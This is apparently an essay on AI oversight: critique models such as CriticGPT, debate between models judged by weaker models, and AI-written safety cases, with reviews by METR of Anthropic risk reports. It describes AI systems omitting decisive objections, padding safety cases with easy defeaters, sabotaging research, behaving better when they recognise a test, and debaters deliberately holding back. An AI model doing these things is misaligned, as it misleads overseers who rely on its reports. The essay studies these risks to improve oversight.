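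The team had contractors insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and describe each bug. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered program, knowing what a good critique should mention. To keep the bugs hard to find, the team asked contractors to check that an existing critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts. Critics trained only on unaltered programs did much worse. Developers could try the same method on a system that writes dialogues, by planting a fault in an answer and rewarding the system only if its skeptic raises that fault.

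CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of the planted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each program. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critique to a human one 63% of the time when the mistakes were ChatGPT's own rather than planted.

The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called flawless. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique, and in 24% of cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters without a critique made as large a reduction to answers first called flawless only 6% of the time. The comparison somewhat overstates CriticGPT's advantage, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged.

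Critique models also invent problems. McAleese and colleagues report that models invented bugs and made trivial complaints much more often than people did. CriticGPT did this less often than ChatGPT, and people who edited CriticGPT's critiques did it less often than CriticGPT alone. Critiques with more comments were more likely to include both the real bug and a false one. Developers can make a critic more cautious, but it will then miss more real problems.

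One of the paper's examples is a program that should open files only inside a folder called "/safedir". The program only checks whether a file's path begins with those characters, so it would also open files in a folder called "/safedir2". CriticGPT pointed out this security hole, but also complained that the program opened files only for reading, which is hardly a fault. An author who wanted the program approved would have had a simulated skeptic raise the complaint about reading and not mention the security hole.

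Most of these results show that people wrote better criticisms, not that they made better decisions. McAleese and colleagues tested decisions directly. They showed contractors two solutions to a hard programming problem, only one of which worked, and gave them 20 minutes to pick it without running any code. Critiques from an early version of the model did not make the contractors significantly more accurate. The researchers had generated many solutions to find pairs this difficult, and they suspect that a single critique was too little effort to expose the bugs.

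### A critic and a weaker judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests when a critic helps a judge that is less capable than the model it judges. One AI model writes an answer, and a second copy of that model reads it and decides whether to agree or disagree. Both then make two rounds of speeches, and a weaker model decides whether the answer is right. In the comparison condition, the first model defends its answer without a critic.

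This critic comes much closer to being independent than a scripted skeptic does. It chooses its own side and objections, and it is told that it loses if it approves a wrong answer or rejects a right one. Nobody trained it for the role, though, so that penalty exists only in its instructions.

The researchers used 976 problems from programming contests and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test in which the solver works out a rule from example grids of colored cells and applies it to a new grid. They used hidden tests or an exact solution to determine which answers were right.

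Their main measure is *macro-F1*, which prevents a judge from scoring well just by accepting everything. In the pairing with the largest model from the Qwen family, about 74 of every 100 answers were right, so a judge who accepted all of them would be 74% accurate without catching a single mistake. Macro-F1 scores the judge separately on right and wrong answers and averages the two scores. Each score is

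F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + mistakes),

where hits are the correct verdicts on that kind of answer, and mistakes are all the judge's errors, of both kinds. Without a critic, the judge in this pairing accepted about 16 of the 26 wrong answers and rejected about 4 of the 74 right ones:

- Right answers: 2 × 70 / (140 + 20) = 0.88
- Wrong answers: 2 × 10 / (20 + 20) = 0.50
- Macro-F1: 0.69

With a critic, the judge accepted about 9 wrong answers and rejected about 3 right ones. The same calculation gives 0.83, so the critic added 14 points.

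The table shows all five pairings. The critic's lead is its macro-F1 minus the judge's macro-F1 when the judge sees only the answer. The lead and the false acceptance rates were calculated from the paper's counts. The last column gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did some checking of its own.

| Author and critic / judge | Critic's lead over the judge | Change in macro-F1 with a critic | Wrong answers accepted, without → with a critic | Judge checked, without → with a critic |
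|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B, code | +19 | +14 | 61% → 33% | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash, puzzles | +16 | +14 | 49% → 22% | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5, puzzles | +12 | +16 | 70% → 47% | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B, code | −6 | +1 (not significant) | 42% → 42% | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B, code | +1 | 0 (not significant) | 38% → 43% | 67% → 53% |

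In the first three pairings, the critic cut false acceptance by 23 to 28 percentage points, measured as a share of wrong answers, and the judges rejected no more right answers than before. Elasky and colleagues report a reduction of 7.3 to 10 points because they count accepted wrong answers as a share of all verdicts. The apparent rise in the last row is small, and the figure without a critic comes from a somewhat larger set of problems.

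The critic helped most when the judge did poorly without it. The 14-point gain in the first row depends partly on the judge's instructions, which originally told it to distrust the author's defense and build its own test. Under simpler instructions, the same judge did better without a critic and about the same with one, so the gain shrank to 7 points. When the researchers also replaced the judge with a model as large as the critic, the gain fell to 2 points and was no longer significant.

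### When the critic helped

Elasky and colleagues propose that for a critic to be useful, it must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check its claims instead of summarizing them. To measure checking, they had Claude Opus read samples of the judges' reasoning and mark whether each judge did its own work, such as tracing the code or building a counterexample. No human spot-checked those ratings, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but a drop from 82% to 31% is too large for a few misread transcripts to explain.

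The gpt-oss judge usually checked the code when it heard only from the author, but mostly stopped once a critic was present. When it saw the critic's opening statement and no later speeches, it checked the code only 16% of the time, against 67% when it saw the answer alone. The smallest Qwen judge fell from 61% to 25% in the same comparison. Adding a critic seems to have led these judges to weigh the two sides' claims, even though their instructions required them to trace the code.

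However, less checking did not measurably harm the gpt-oss judge, whose false acceptance rate stayed at 42%. The five pairings also cannot show whether both conditions are necessary, because the conditions held together in three pairings and failed together in two. In the gpt-oss pairing, the critic was worse than the judge, so even a judge that checked everything would have had little to gain from the critic.

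A second speaker doesn't help just by adding more argument. In the two Qwen pairings, the researchers tested a setup with no critic, in which two authors each defended an answer. The larger judge did no better than with one author, and the smaller judge did significantly worse.

The critics' records also provide real numbers for the earlier calculation of how much evidence a failed search for faults gives that an answer is right. The largest Qwen critic approved 95% of right answers and 27% of wrong ones, so its approval raised the probability that an answer was right from 74% to 91%. The Opus critic approved 97% of right answers but 51% of wrong ones, so its approval raised the probability only from about 60% to 74%. A reader who saw one approval from each could not tell that Qwen's was stronger evidence. The critics rejected a right answer in 1% to 2% of their decisions on puzzles and 3%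 to 11% on code. The researchers suggest that an invented account of what a program does is easier to believe than an invented rule for a puzzle, because a judge can check the rule against the examples.

### Critics that dropped or missed the objection

The paper prints three full transcripts, and in each of them the critic failed in a way that a scripted skeptic might.

In one puzzle, every example turned a small pattern into a 20-by-20 grid that contained the original pattern. The author's grid contained it twice, at the top left and the bottom right. The critic objected that an example of the same size had no copy at the bottom right, but it dropped the objection because a different example did, and it approved the answer. The judge compared the corners itself, found that the pattern appeared exactly once in every example, and rejected the grid, which had 165 wrong cells out of 400. The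 same judge had accepted a wrong answer to this puzzle when it heard only from the author. Although the critic dropped its objection, the judge could still read it in the transcript, whereas an author scripting the exchange could have deleted it.

Another critic approved a program that is meant to build a tree diagram to given specifications but answers "Yes" to some specifications that no tree can meet. While preparing its first speech, the critic found an input on which the program would fail. It had been instructed not to change its position, so it wrote that the program was correct. The judge tried a similar input and rejected the program, perhaps with help from the critic's reasoning, which is part of the printed transcript. The paper's commentary credits the critic with the winning argument, but the critic never made it. The critic had become something like a simulated critic because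 its instructions fixed its conclusion in advance.

The third transcript comes closest to the danger for the engineer. The problem asks how many points on a grid someone must block to seal off every point within a given distance of the center. The author's program rounds the distance up to a power of two and multiplies by four, which gives 16 for a distance of 4, but the correct answer is 20. The critic objected because it misread the program as multiplying the unrounded distance by four, and in its second speech it accepted the author's formula. The judge noticed the misreading and accepted the wrong answer with 99% confidence. (The paper faults the judge for ignoring a valid counterexample, an input of zero, but the printed program handles zero correctly.) A single case can't show that the failed objection raised the judge's confidence, but the judge spent much of its verdict refuting the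 critic and never tested a distance of 4.

### What the replies added

Elasky and colleagues tested whether the speeches mattered by showing the judge only the answer and the critic's opening statement. In the three pairings where the critic helped, the judges scored about the same with and without the speeches and gave the same verdict on 94% to 99% of answers, so nearly all of the benefit came from the opening statement. Leaving out the speeches cut the cost by almost two thirds on the largest Qwen pairing.

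In a dialogue with a simulated critic, the exchange after the objection is supposed to reassure the reader. If these results carry over, a capable evaluator would learn very little from that exchange, and the engineer would learn about as much from a list of objections, which also has no concession at the end.

The speeches did change the smallest judge's verdicts, moving 104 from rejection to acceptance and only 28 the other way. By the paper's counts, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from about 32% to 43%, while the share of right answers it rejected fell from about 18% to 12%. Its overall error rate hardly changed, from 22.6% to 22.4%. Outcome C in the table of twenty answers shows the same pattern.

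The speeches also included further statements from the critic, so the author's replies were not the only addition, and the judge was a small model whose reactions may not resemble a person's. Still, this result comes closer than any other in the study to measuring how answering a critic affects a weak evaluator. Replies did help the weak judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiment, but the critic in that experiment had learned to invent errors. Replies to objections may be worth reading mainly when the critic has an incentive to make things up, which a skeptic scripted to concede does not have.

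### Do people check less when a critic is present?

The judges that stopped checking were AI models, but the OpenAI experiments offer some indirect evidence about people. Saunders and colleagues' labelers submitted about 50% more criticisms when they had the model's critiques than when they worked alone. But they took roughly as many criticisms from the model as unaided labelers found, so they must have written only about half as many of their own.

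That doesn't prove they looked less carefully. Many of the flaws they would have described were probably already on the model's list, and clicking a ready-made criticism is easier than typing one. They also spent about as long on each summary as people without help, or slightly longer.

The contractors who worked with CriticGPT show a similar pattern. McAleese and colleagues gave them a review that the model had already filled in and recorded what they changed. The contractors often deleted comments but added new ones less often. People seem readier to judge the objections in front of them than to look for missing ones.

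An experiment on this question could use programs with planted bugs. Some reviewers would check a program without a critique, and others would check it with a critique that mentions only trivial faults. If the second group found the planted bug less often, the weak critique would have reduced their own checking. A third group could read about the same trivial faults in a dialogue where the author answers each one and the critic concedes.

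## AI-written safety arguments that answer their own objections

Before anyone runs the migration script, managers at the company that owns the customer records might ask for more than a list of faults. They might want a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Regulators require safety cases in several dangerous industries, and AI developers have begun to write them about their own models. A careful author states reasons to doubt the argument's claims or inferences, called *defeaters*, and answers each one.

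A safety case that answers defeaters, meaning possible objections to its argument, is a refutational two-sided message written as an engineering document. If one AI system writes the whole safety case, the defeaters come from a simulated critic, even though that critic has no name or dialogue.

### A small safety case

Suppose an AI system writes a safety case for the script. The main claim is that the script will lose no customer data. The evidence is a trial run in which the script copied 1,000 test records and all 1,000 arrived. The system must also explain why this evidence is enough to support the claim. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl et al., 2025) calls this explanation a *side-claim*. Here the side-claim is that the test records resemble the real ones.

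The system then lists three defeaters and answers them:

| What the defeater attacks | Defeater | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| The claim | A misspelled column name would cause the script to lose addresses. | The script compares all column names first and halts at a mismatch. |
| The evidence | The script's log may count failed copies as successes. | A separate query found all 1,000 records in the new database. |
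| The step from evidence to claim | The real database is 50 times larger, so the script may run out of memory. | The script copies 500 rows at a time, whatever the size of the database. |

All three replies are true, and the list looks systematic because it has a defeater for each part of the argument. But the AI system made up the test records and gave each one a key. The real database has several hundred rows without keys, and the script will drop them. The table omits the decisive defeater, which is that the test records don't include any rows without keys.

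Suppose, for illustration, that a well-informed reviewer would put the risk of losing data at 1% from column names, 1% from failures hidden by the log, 2% from memory and 30% from empty keys. If these risks don't overlap, they total 34%. The three replies remove the first three risks, which add up to 4 percentage points. A 30% risk remains, although the document shows no open objection.

### Authors who look for confirmation

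Human authors leave out decisive objections too. In 2011 Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, argued that safety cases invite confirmation bias. People who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and read ambiguous evidence in its favor. She proposed that analysts instead try to show how the system could be unsafe.

The standard example is the Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft. One caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard, although the aircraft had a recently completed safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people responsible for the safety case had assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway. An outside company was supposed to advise independently, but it supported the work without checking it properly, so its support was no better evidence of safety than a simulated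 critic's would be.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) raises the related concern that AI alignment researchers have often presented the safety case as a justification written after development has finished. In older industries, engineers are supposed to use the safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. An author who starts after development has a finished product to defend, and so has more to lose from discovering a serious defeater.

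Some methods require authors to write counterarguments. In *eliminative argumentation*, which John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein developed at Carnegie Mellon University, confidence in a claim grows as the author eliminates reasons to doubt it, called defeaters. They write the result as the number of defeaters eliminated, followed by the number identified. The safety case for the migration script would score 3|3.

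This pair accurately records the work, but it is a poor measure of safety if the author chooses the defeaters. The AI system could add ten more easy defeaters, answer them all, and score 13|13. If it then added the defeater about the empty keys and admitted that it had no reply, the score would be 13|14. A reader who took the score as a measure of confidence would prefer the misleading 13|13 document to the candid 13|14 one. Farina and colleagues found the same weakness in rules that require people to disclose a fixed number of items.

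Reviewers might still notice the gap, but in Saunders and colleagues' experiment, people who had a model's critiques missed more than half of the flaws planted in short summaries, and a safety case can be hundreds of pages long. Researchers could plant a decisive flaw in a safety case and test whether reviewers approve it more often when the author has answered a few trivial defeaters.

### Language models as authors and as objectors

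*SmartGSN* (2024), which describes a tool for managing safety cases, lists one study in which GPT-4 generated them and three in which language models looked for defeaters. It quotes a definition of a defeater as "any knowledge gap that prevents complete or perfect confidence" in the case. By that definition, no author could list every defeater of a real system, so the value of a list of answered defeaters depends on which ones someone chose to include.

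Studies suggest that models can find good defeaters. Gohar and Lutz (2024), in *CoDefeater*, tried the method on two systems, and the models found both known defeaters and feasible ones that nobody had foreseen. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) had earlier reported that GPT-4 Turbo could use the notation of eliminative argumentation and produce several types of defeater. Both studies are old for this field, and newer models can probably do better.

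These models were asked to attack a safety case, so they were closer to critique models than to simulated critics. The results show that a model can supply useful objections, but not that it would include them in a document whose approval it was trained to win. If anything, the more serious worry is that a model might choose weak objections, not that it would fail to think of strong ones, because a model that can think of many good defeaters can also recognize which are easiest to answer and could include only those.

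The valid defeaters that a model finds are easier to count than those it misses. Researchers can compare the model's list with one from experts, but the experts may have missed some too. Biologists have a similar problem when they count the fish in a lake, and one of their methods would work here. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

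Suppose that an AI system lists 20 valid defeaters, an outside reviewer lists 15 without seeing the system's list, and 10 appear on both. The system found 10 of the reviewer's 15, or two thirds. If it found two thirds of all the defeaters there are, the total is

20 × 15 / 10 = 30.

Together the lists contain 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 defeaters, so about 5 are still missing.

Suppose that a second copy of the same model writes the other list. It also finds 20 defeaters, and 18 of them match. The estimated total is 20 × 20 / 18, or about 22, and the two lists together contain 22. The search appears complete, but the formula assumes independent searches, and two copies of one model tend to miss the same defeaters. Even with separate reviewers, the estimate is probably too low, since a defeater that is hard for one reviewer to spot is usually hard for the other.

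### How well models judge safety proposals

An AI system could also take over the reviewer's job. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) is about using software to assess the defeaters that language models write. If software also assessed the replies, a safety case could go from first draft to approval without a person thinking about what it left out.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested a related kind of judgment. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write proposals for AI safety research and asked experienced researchers to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each group of proposals alone, discussed disagreements in pairs, then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only judgments that researchers had marked as strongly confident, and only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points. This left 92 pairs in which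 the researchers considered one proposal clearly better.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the preferred proposal in 60% of proposal pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that human researchers would do so in 77%. They got this figure by taking scores from researchers in the other discussion pair, choosing one at random for each proposal. On the 50 proposal pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

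With so few pairs, the margin of error for each model is about 10 percentage points, so Fable 5 may have done only slightly better than guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were near chance, although both were among the best models at general tasks. Baig and colleagues think future models could match human researchers.

The models may have been capable of more. A commenter on *TASTE*'s LessWrong post pointed out that Fable 5 did little written reasoning and couldn't search the web, and estimated that the human researchers had spent only about 10 minutes on each proposal.

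Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the two proposals addressed different questions. If those 74 are among the 92 pairs, it was right on only about 4 of the other 18, where both proposals addressed the same question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models give too much weight to how well a proposal answers the question it was given. A judge that does this might also approve a safety case because every reply addresses its defeater, without checking whether the defeaters were the right ones. This is an inference, because the test used research proposals, which contain no answered defeaters and don't claim that a system is safe.

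Estimated agreement among the human researchers was 53% before discussion and rose to 68% afterward, counting only strongly confident judgments. Some disagreements were about how well a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread the proposal. A colleague who has read the text separately can correct a misreading, but a simulated critic is likely to share it, because the system that misread the old database also writes the critic's objections.

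### An independent critic of a developer's argument

Safety arguments from AI developers show what an outside critic can add. The *Risk Report* (August 2026) from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, includes an argument that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through *misalignment*, which means pursuing aims that their developers did not intend. One of the argument's eight main claims is "Threat modeling is sufficient", by which Anthropic claims to have considered enough of the ways in which things could go wrong. The safety case for the migration script would fail at the equivalent claim.

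The report also lists four limitations of this argument. The models might have stronger hidden capabilities than Anthropic believes. Their abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as they grow. They might more often recognize that they are being tested. And some misalignment might appear only in particular situations, where it would be harder to find and more harmful than expected.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic's conclusion as their best guess, but based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and much less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were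 not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

A verdict of "low risk" would have hidden this disagreement. An argument that models are safe because they can't do much harm will stop holding as they improve, whereas one based on alignment training might last longer. Readers who saw only the limitations Anthropic listed could have missed METR's criticism that most of the argument's support came from a single part of it, and believed that the argument was basically sound and had four weak points.

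Jurkovic and colleagues also concluded that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They based this on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. Anthropic's report has a separate section on the limitations of monitoring, but public readers could not have weighed those limitations against the missing examples.

The reviewers reached these conclusions using only Anthropic's internal version of the report, in what they describe as a fairly lightweight review. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes after hearing from the company. The veto would matter more if the review had been favorable, because readers would then have to wonder whether Anthropic had blocked a critical one.

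An earlier review found an omission much like the empty keys. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* objected that AI could greatly speed up AI research long before it could do all of the work. An argument that a model can't replace researchers could therefore be correct and still miss this danger. METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

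Outside objections can also improve the author's own list. In March, METR (2026) reviewed another Anthropic report, on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage people's work. METR's main disagreement was about tests of the model's behavior, because a model that recognizes a test may behave better than it otherwise would. By August, Anthropic listed this possibility as one of four limitations, although it may have done so for other reasons.

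The August report also contains a review by Claude. Claude did not write Anthropic's argument, so it isn't strictly a simulated critic. But Anthropic trained it, gave it information and published its review, and the argument is about Claude models. METR, by contrast, chooses its own objections and gains nothing directly if readers accept Anthropic's argument, though a reviewer who hopes to be invited back might soften its criticism.

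### What outside critics are allowed to see

Other METR reviews required much more than the report. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied an unredacted draft and a draft of its internal review, answered written questions, and let METR interview employees. A reviewer with only the document can find gaps in the reasoning, but usually needs data or people to find gaps in the evidence. In the migration example, a colleague who had only the safety case might ask where the test records came from, but would need access to the old database to learn that hundreds of real rows have no key.

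Access doesn't help the public much if the critic can't repeat what it saw. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on a private version of the August report and extensive other data. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic withheld from the public most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers move faster.

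METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It was therefore in a very different position from an engineer reading a finished dialogue. Readers of METR's assessment know that something is missing and roughly what kind of thing it is, so they can discount for it, as Grossman's buyers do when a box of apples has no label. They still have to trust METR's reading of the hidden evidence, much of which METR said had several plausible interpretations.

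A critic also needs a claim that could turn out to be false. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that AI companies don't make structured, standardized claims about risk that outsiders could cleanly verify or falsify. The field also has no settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to undermine human control. A critic can refute the claim that the script copies every row by finding one it dropped. The claim that a risk is "low" is much harder to refute, because the author and critic may disagree about what would count against it.

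### A safety case that depends on an opponent

Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case based on debate. They imagine an AI system that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The company trains the system through debate to prevent this. Their argument has four main claims: the system has become good at debate, good debaters are mostly honest, the system will stay honest while it is in use, and the company can tolerate the errors that remain.

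The first two claims depend on the opponent being able to find the flaw in a false answer and the judge being able to follow the opponent's explanation. A dishonest debater may be able to hide an error in an argument so large that an equally able opponent can't find it. Buhl and colleagues therefore need a form of debate in which this tactic fails.

Training must also lead both debaters to try their strongest arguments. A system that was trying to avoid being changed might never make certain arguments, and training can't reward arguments that are never made. If two copies of one model both held back, each would face a weak critic, even though the rules rewarded attacking. The sketch assumes that developers can rule this out with "exploration guarantees". In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, a real opponent did discourage some kinds of cheating, but nothing suggests that those models were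 deliberately holding back.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* also shows how an author can address defeaters without claiming to have resolved them all. Buhl and colleagues say a safety case should explain what its authors have done about each defeater or why it isn't a concern. They concede that their own argument "is not strong with current techniques" and set out the research needed to strengthen it. An AI system trained to win approval would have little reason to make that concession. Reviewers could reward it for doing so, but only if they could tell an honest admission from a harmless one added for effect.
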